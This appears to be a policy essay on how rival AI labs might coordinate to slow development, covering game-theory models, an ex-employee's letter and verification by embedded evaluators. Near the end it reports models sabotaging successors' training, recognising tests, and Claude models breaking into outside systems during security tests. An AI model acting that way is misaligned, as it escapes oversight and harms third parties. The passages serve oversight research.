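Government pressure can't easily explain why the frameworks took the form they did. The White House commitments of July 2023 had no thresholds at which a company would have to stop. Ten months later, 16 companies accepted such thresholds in Seoul. In between, Anthropic and then OpenAI had shown that a company could publish thresholds and stay in business, which must have made it easier for officials to ask everyone else to do the same. Anthropic's example probably reached Meta and xAI mostly through governments, and not because either company was losing recruits over it.

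The hiring mechanism is more plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for many of the same safety researchers. They moved early, and no law required them to. But they also employed plenty of people who would have wanted a framework whatever Anthropic did, and Amodei's unnamed X doesn't help to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic still seems to deserve some credit. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post that calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed", counts it in Anthropic's favour that the company has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

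Since January 2026, the law has made it much harder to learn anything from which developers publish a framework. Rivals can also copy a lab that weakens its commitments. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, notes that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed earlier commitments to pause.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he had lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. His view hardened in the three months after he left, during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety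 and journalists.

Zarkesh's argument starts from the belief, held by most of his former colleagues, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If so, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, but that case weakens whenever a competitor turns out to be more responsible than Anthropic thought. The company therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, particularly Sam Altman and OpenAI. Individual employees have the same incentive, since a kinder view of OpenAI would make them less comfortable with their own work. Zarkesh includes himself, and EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him calling his earlier attitude to Altman "far too cynical".

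He thinks this attitude undermines the race to the top through its effect on rivals. If Anthropic has alienated the people it wants to influence, he writes, "it is difficult to lead them by example".

His main evidence is Amodei's response to a disclosure by OpenAI. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

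The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower number means better prediction. At *L* = 0.69, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen roughly seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year.

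In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admits that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. He also proposes "common limits", based partly on perplexity, that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

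Amodei's essay came out about a week later, as Zarkesh was finishing the letter, and mentioned the disclosure in one sentence. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立* (2026), a Chinese article about the letter, counts 4,033 words in the essay and translates the sentence, in which Amodei welcomes OpenAI's publication of a perplexity-based measure as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities. Zarkesh took the brief mention as dismissive. But the sentence is friendly, and most of the essay is about legislation and Anthropic's own commitments, so the brevity is rather weak evidence of contempt, although it fits with the harsher things Amodei has said about OpenAI elsewhere.

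Zarkesh criticizes Anthropic but also calls its effort to push the industry in good directions "very sincere". He credits it with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, doing valuable alignment research, working on regulation and raising awareness of AI's risks. He gives it "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices it made alone: bringing in embedded evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. According to Faisal, he wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly, instead of through essays and social media posts.

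Faisal, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. But on 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the OpenAI article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, "responding in kind". He thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

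This is some evidence against Zarkesh's prediction that Anthropic would find it hard to meet OpenAI halfway, though it came only days after he published it. It supports the general idea of leading by example rather well. OpenAI gave away a closely guarded secret without asking for a promise, and within two weeks Anthropic, whose chief executive says he can't trust OpenAI, had done something similar. OpenAI had also been quick to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators in September, so the companies' opinions of each other haven't stopped them from copying each other.

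Alienation may also matter less than Zarkesh fears if the pressure comes from employees. In February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing AI companies over their terms, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic evidently still had these employees' sympathy, but OpenAI stepped in anyway when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract.

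Zarkesh is more convincing when he says that most ways of slowing down together will need some trust. Each lab can publish its loss curve on its own, but a common limit has to mean the same thing for everyone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their log-perplexity. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 91 for both. If the first lab's model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second's splits it into 182, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 would stop the second lab but let the first continue.

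Measuring per word or per character would solve this problem, but somebody would still have to choose the test data and the limit. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a perplexity limit because it expects one to suit its competitive position. Example can lead two labs to share their curves, but it can't settle what the limit should be.

### Whether a careful competitor speeds up the race

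A much older objection is that a safety-minded company does more harm by joining the race than good by setting an example. Critics apply it even to the years before Anthropic, because Amodei and several of his co-founders had worked on scaling up GPT-3 at OpenAI. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has since sped up the race considerably by pushing the frontier forward and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He says it has also helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

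Amodei grants part of this. He writes that there is "a real tension", because the leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz is more critical. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because the "top" Anthropic has reached is still far from safe enough.

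The best reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Several companies can build powerful AI, and if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers and customers would mostly go to the others. Anthropic may therefore have little effect on when dangerous systems arrive, but it could have a large effect on how companies build them. It can show that a safeguard is affordable, and officials and rivals pay more attention to a successful company than to a critic without a product. Amodei adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

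Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, isn't satisfied with this. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei could answer that he is trying to do this by calling for speed limits on the whole industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, still judged in September that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

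The reply also doesn't justify everything Anthropic now does. If the race would go on without a careful company, that company has a reason to be near the front but not much reason to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic once planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, but gave this up over time.

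A lead could be worth its drawbacks if Anthropic meant to use it by pausing development to work on safety while the others caught up. CA23 presents this as the plan and predicts that the lead will be less than a month when that time comes. A company in second place would have less influence with recruits and officials, but it would also stop setting a pace that everyone else feels obliged to match.

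## The view that competition defeats goodwill unless rules bind everyone

Lab B's chief executive may like Lab A's chief executive and share Lab A's worries, yet B may still break its promise to delay a release. On the pessimistic view, this can happen without anyone at B being dishonest, because B benefits from releasing early whether or not A waits. A can foresee this, so it won't wait either.

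In July 2026, Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The name matters because trust can solve the problem in a very similar game, the assurance game, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

### One round

Suppose each lab must either hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The letters below stand for how good each outcome is for the two labs, with A's payoff first. The payoffs include everything a lab cares about, so a lab that worries about safety would place a high value on mutual restraint.

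| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Lab A would rather wait along with B than race ahead of it, but waiting alone is the worst outcome. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, then holding back is worth 4*q* to A on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is at least as good when *q* is 2/3 or more. For any payoffs of this kind, the condition is

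*q* ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

This is an assurance game. Both labs hold back if they expect restraint from each other, and neither regrets it. If they expect a race, they both race, although each would have preferred mutual restraint. A lab that knows nothing about its rival and gives it a 50% chance of holding back will race.

The more rivals A has, the more it must trust each one. If A has four rivals and any one of them can break the bargain, A needs a 2/3 chance that all four will hold back. If they decide independently, A has to be about 90% sure of each. This is a problem for Amodei's selective trust, because being almost certain of Google DeepMind doesn't help much if OpenAI, Meta and xAI can each break the bargain.

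If T rises to 5, racing ahead of a rival that waits becomes the best outcome, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which exceeds the value of waiting, 4*q*, by 2 − *q*. Since *q* can't be above 1, racing is always better by at least one point. A would do better by racing even if it trusted B completely.

Most descriptions of the AI race fit both games. Axios explains that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. That holds whether T is 3 or 5. Altman's remark to reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" also fits both games. Telling them apart requires knowing what a lab would do if it were certain that all its rivals would wait.

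### Repeated bargains and decisive leads

Repeating the game gives B something to lose, as it did for Hardin's kind of trust, but how much depends on how quickly A notices cheating. Let δ be the weight that a lab gives each round relative to the one before. It is less than 1 because companies prefer to have their money early and because the relationship may end. Suppose that A discovers any cheating after *k* rounds and then races for good. By keeping its word, B gets R in every round. By cheating, it gets T for *k* rounds and P from then on. Keeping its word is at least as good if

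R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which means that δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, the right-hand side is 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.33 if A notices after one round and about 0.76 if A needs four. Neither threshold is very demanding. If a round is a month and labs discount the future only because the race may end, a lab with δ = 0.76 expects the race to last about four more months.

Repetition also makes trust useful again. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that each lab either races from the start or holds back until it catches the other cheating. Over the whole game, B gains more from mutual restraint than from cheating, so the labs are in an assurance game. If A would notice cheating after one round, it should hold back when it thinks B is at least 11% likely to do the same. If A would need four rounds, the threshold rises to 42%. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage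 and Hadfield (2019) argue more generally that repeated prisoner's dilemmas are usually easier to solve than single ones, because players can build trust early and retaliate later.

But A can only retaliate if the game goes on. Suppose B uses its four undetected months to build an AI system that speeds up its own research so much that A can never catch up. Racing in response would then not hurt B. If such a lead were certain, and B earned 5 in every round instead of the 4 from restraint, cheating would be better for B at any value of δ, however patient B was.

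B can do better by cheating even if it isn't certain to gain a decisive lead. With δ = 0.9 and four rounds of undetected cheating, a chance above 49% is enough, or about 18% if winning would be worth 10 a round. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about how AI will develop can disagree as a result about whether to trust a rival. The threat to stop cooperating can deter cheating if progress is slow and steady, but not if one lab may suddenly leap ahead. Askell and colleagues likewise think that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

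Even without a leap, restraint may get harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, while computing power on both sides doubles every six months. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. Two years into the pause, the capability gap is the same, but the follower would need only 5.74 months because it has far more chips. The leader has less time to respond to cheating, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can be sustained until month 18.9. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

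Rival American labs are in a worse position than these two countries. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

### How many racers, how hostile and how well informed

The two-lab game takes the payoffs as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety the racers would give up. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

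A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

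Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
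| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it bears less of the risk that it adds by cutting corners. (The effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than caution, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks.)

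Enmity between labs always makes things worse. Armstrong and colleagues write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," because a lab that minds less about losing will take fewer risks to win. OpenAI's founders, who feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, would have rated high on enmity, and so might people at Anthropic who think that OpenAI would handle AGI badly. Getting to know one another could therefore do some good, even if it never produces a promise that anyone can rely on.

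In the model, public information about capabilities can reduce safety. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a team that knows it is barely ahead gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. On this reasoning, OpenAI could have made the race more dangerous by publishing its perplexity figures in November, which showed everybody how close it was.

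However, teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to race better. They also choose their safety level once, in a race that ends when one team wins. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that in many industries a company that comes second does better because it can learn from the first company's mistakes. If so, T may be lower than the racers think.

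*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how racing shortens the most dangerous period of AI development. In the model, three racing labs get through that period in 18 months, while a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69. Each lab races harder as more labs join. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which counts against the hope that a careful company can slow the field by example.

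Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if every lab published its capability findings at once, because no lab could then get ahead. This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, where public information is dangerous because knowing a rival's strength gives a lab a reason to race. Sharing all findings removes the lead that labs would be racing to gain.

### Five ways to make cooperation easier

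Askell and colleagues, who wrote their paper when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, identify five factors that help companies cooperate on responsible development. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else. One factor is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs.

| Factor | In the two-lab game | An example |
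|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *q* | B lets A see its plans and its work |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Customers pay more for safe models |
| Low exposure | Higher S | Customers stay with A although its model is late |
| Low advantage | Lower T | A court makes B pay for harm done by a rushed model |
| Shared downside | Lower P | Customers avoid both labs if both rush |

In the assurance game with a threshold of 2/3, a one-point improvement in any of the four payoffs lowers the threshold to 1/2. Lab A can therefore combine trust in B with changes to B's incentives, and a small change in incentives can make up for a good deal of missing trust. If A learns that B has less to gain by cheating, A has more reason to trust B, and B has more reason to trust A because it expects A to hold back. But a lab that visibly loses trust in its rival can give the rival a reason to lose trust in return.

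Two labs that are neck and neck have more to gain by cheating, which is bad news for companies only a few months apart.

The paper also considers why drug companies, which have plenty to gain by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. It suggests the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe products expensive, so competition can be fierce without being dangerous if something enforces a minimum standard of safety.

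Companies can sometimes set minimum safety standards themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Researchers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's similar programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions. If so, one of the best examples of self-regulation depends partly on the state.

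### How people play the game

Mathematical models assume that players calculate, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An Unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased that player's own risk of a setback at the end. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

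The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had expected people to play more safely when it was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. A player's general appetite for risk also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The other player's choices mattered much more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, and players who began with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, so the results are weaker evidence than a test of a prediction. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the same game to leading language models, which adopted more extreme policies than people had.

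This experiment gives the pessimists some support. A 90% risk of losing everything did not stop people from choosing Unsafe, and falling behind seems to be the kind of situation in which a lab would break a promise. But these players tended to answer Safe with Safe, whereas people simply playing a prisoner's dilemma would have chosen Unsafe whatever their opponents did. Also, a reckless player endangered only their own winnings, while a reckless lab might ruin its rivals too.

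### What a binding rule would do

A rule can change the payoffs directly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, a government fine of 1.5 points on any lab that races would lower T to 3.5 and P to 0.5. The labs would then be in an assurance game, and A should hold back if it thinks B will do so with a probability of at least 1/2. With a fine of more than 2, holding back is best whatever B does, so A doesn't need to trust B. If the government catches racing only half the time, the fine has to be more than 4 to have the same effect.

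The strongest argument for law over goodwill is that a promise between chief executives barely changes the payoffs, apart from some embarrassment for whoever breaks it. A large enough fine does change them, and it also gives a chief executive a reason to offer investors who want the product released sooner.

Some lab employees draw a similar conclusion. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July appeal to the US government: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

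OpenAI had taken a firmer position in June. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework on the grounds that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". OpenAI argues that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. It expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up AI development. In a later statement, OpenAI complained that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and called for public standards and independent verification instead.

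At almost the same time, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause. It also thought that a slowdown without a coordinated global mechanism could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, so neither company was offering to rely on goodwill. The two companies did disagree about who should take the lead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presents them as wanting different approaches.

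However, the rules that OpenAI proposed in June would not have made Lab B wait. A government body would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If the body missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies would face enforceable consequences for breaking their safety and reporting duties. These duties might lower T a little, since B would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them, but a lab could follow every rule and still release its model two months before its rival.

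The rules also have to cover everyone who matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes cases in which a government restrains its own labs while a foreign follower keeps racing. Some of these rules lower the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that somebody does. They slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up by building a very powerful system of its own. Gan therefore treats restraint by rival countries as something they have to agree on between themselves, with no higher authority that can fine either of them. If so, government control moves the problem of trust from companies to countries, which have even fewer ways to punish each other.

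### The reply that a disaster would hurt everyone

The pessimistic argument assumes that a lab gains more by racing while its rivals hold back (T) than by joining them in restraint (R). But if racing could cause a disaster that ruins the winner too, a lab should prefer mutual restraint. The labs would then be in an assurance game, and many of their leaders talk as if they are. At Davos, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and conclude that each firm would like to slow down as long as its rivals do.

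This is easy to say on a stage, but simple arithmetic shows that it could be sincere. Suppose that racing ahead is worth 5 if all goes well but causes a disaster with probability *h*. If a disaster is worth 0 to the lab, because the lab counts only the loss of its business, then T is 5(1 − *h*), which is less than 4 if *h* is above 20%. If the lab counts a disaster as −45, because its staff also care whether the world survives, then T is less than 4 if *h* is above 2%. Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous they think their own models are and how much they care about anything besides profit.

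In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can improve its AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while the capability level society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, it risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

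The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of the danger of racing. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down together is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not. In between, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

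In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.9, just inside the middle region. The leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. In conditions like these, a lab could slow down first to see whether anyone follows, and lose little if no one does. It would lose more by trying this in safer conditions.

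But if a firm can hide its newest model from its rival for a while, racing remains a possible outcome no matter how high the hazard is. In the middle region, hiding the model for long enough can also make joint restraint impossible.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed the benefit of winning the race, self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

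Labs may not hold back even if a disaster would hurt them all. Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* gets 0 from a disaster, yet most still cut corners, accepting a slightly higher risk of ruin for a better chance of winning. Labs also don't all see the same risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when players disagree about how likely an AI is to go wrong. Suppose Lab A puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it wins and 30% if Lab B wins, and B believes the reverse. Each then has a reason to get ahead because it fears a disaster. Anthropic's case for staying near the frontier partly resembles this reasoning, as Zarkesh noticed.

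Even if a lab gains less by racing while others hold back (T) than by holding back along with them (R), it still needs to believe that they will hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. In their model, firms that trust each other too little race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or keep racing until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

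The amount of trust firms need before they stop racing depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped, and faster news isn't always better. In one example, the technology is very dangerous and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof is too risky. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, neither stops, because each prefers to race until it sees the other stop. If it takes less than about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will quickly do the same.

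So the reply changes what the labs need. In a prisoner's dilemma, Lab A needs someone to punish B, whereas in an assurance game it may be enough to show A that B has stopped, which the labs could arrange without waiting for a law. But the labs may not all be in the same game. If four would honour a joint delay and a fifth thinks the danger is a myth, T is still 5 for the fifth lab, and no evidence of the others' restraint will persuade it to wait.

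## The view that checking can take the place of trust

Labs that would hold back if others did still need a way to check that the others have. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic writes that if there were systems for checking that every lab had stopped, it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lab B asked Lab A to take its word for two months, whereas Anthropic would prefer that labs not have to rely on each other's word.

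The offer committed Anthropic to little, because nobody could yet meet the condition. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that none of the machinery needed for such a pause existed and that no rival had agreed. Scientific American noted that the offer came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and quoted a sceptic who was sure that Elon Musk would never slow down. Anthropic also wrote "we expect", which is a weaker commitment than "we promise". But rivals could test Anthropic's sincerity by building the checks and stopping. If Anthropic then carried on, everyone would know that it hadn't meant what it said.

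Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, acknowledge that the checks would be hard to build. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They think that even noticing a breach, which is less demanding than proving that everyone has complied, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," they write, and the inputs to a training run have many innocent uses. They mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case where verification worked, but add that such regimes took decades to build "both the infrastructure and the trust", so even their best example of checking needed some trust.

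### Why evaluators come first

In his September essay, Amodei set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
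3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to how hard compliance is to verify.

He says that the steps don't strictly have to happen in this order. But he calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*", and there are good reasons to begin with them. A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's consent, but the other two steps require the consent of others. If Lab A and Lab B agreed on a speed limit tomorrow, neither would have anyone inside the other lab who could say whether it was keeping to the limit. An evaluator who arrived on the day of the agreement would also need time to learn what is normal at that company.

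Amodei's idea of pacing already includes evaluators. He defines it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties confirming that they have. Without that confirmation, each company would judge its own pace. In November he proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits.

### What an evaluator would have to see

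Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the limits of these tests. A model may already have done harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by AI, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

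Lab A also cannot tell from a test of Lab B's current product whether B is using the two months to train the next one. To confirm that B is holding back, an evaluator would need to see inside the company, and B could try to hide a breach in several ways.

| What B promises | What an evaluator would check | How B could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No new large training run | Schedules, logs and saved versions of models | Train at another site, or split the run into jobs that look like small experiments |
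| No extra compute for making models more capable | Records of what all of B's chips are doing | Label the work as safety research or as serving customers |
| No use of the new model inside the company | Usage logs and conversations with staff | Give the model to a small team on a separate system |
| Prompt reports of dangerous incidents | Transcripts of what the models did | Withhold transcripts, or avoid searching them |

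Internal use of a model is probably the hardest to keep secret, because the lab benefits only if people use the model, and any of them might mention it to an evaluator. A hidden training run involves fewer people who could reveal it. An evaluator can examine a known run in detail, but to show that no other run exists, someone has to account for nearly all of B's chips, including those it rents.

Incidents are different because B itself may not know about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and, on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while putting together files for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth case among them. It then searched about 481 million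 transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

A rival that relied on what Anthropic said in July would have had the wrong number, though nobody had lied. The outside check helped before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic had to collect the files for it. This is a good reason to use outside evaluators even at a company that everyone trusts.

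### How a finding could reach a rival

Lab A needs to know whether Lab B is keeping to the delay, but not how B's model works. B's evaluator could tell A in one sentence whether B is complying, but explaining how it knows would be harder.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a procedure that could be adapted for this. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts could be shared, METR published a single report. It assessed companies rather than particular models and designed the exercise to be repeated, so rivals would not have to wait for a product launch to learn something.

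But the facts a company most wants to keep private may be the ones its rivals most need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what any limit on pace would have to measure. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

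Anthropic had a sound reason for this, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would probably speed up the race. But a rival has to accept METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them, so it has to place a good deal of trust in METR instead of in Anthropic.

A finding also has to arrive in time, because restraint is harder to sustain the longer cheating goes unnoticed. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later, when a two-month delay would already have been over. Lab A would need something much quicker than a public report, such as a standing arrangement for B's evaluator to alert A as soon as B breaks its word.

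### Who has let evaluators in

Anthropic gave METR access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it did so because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

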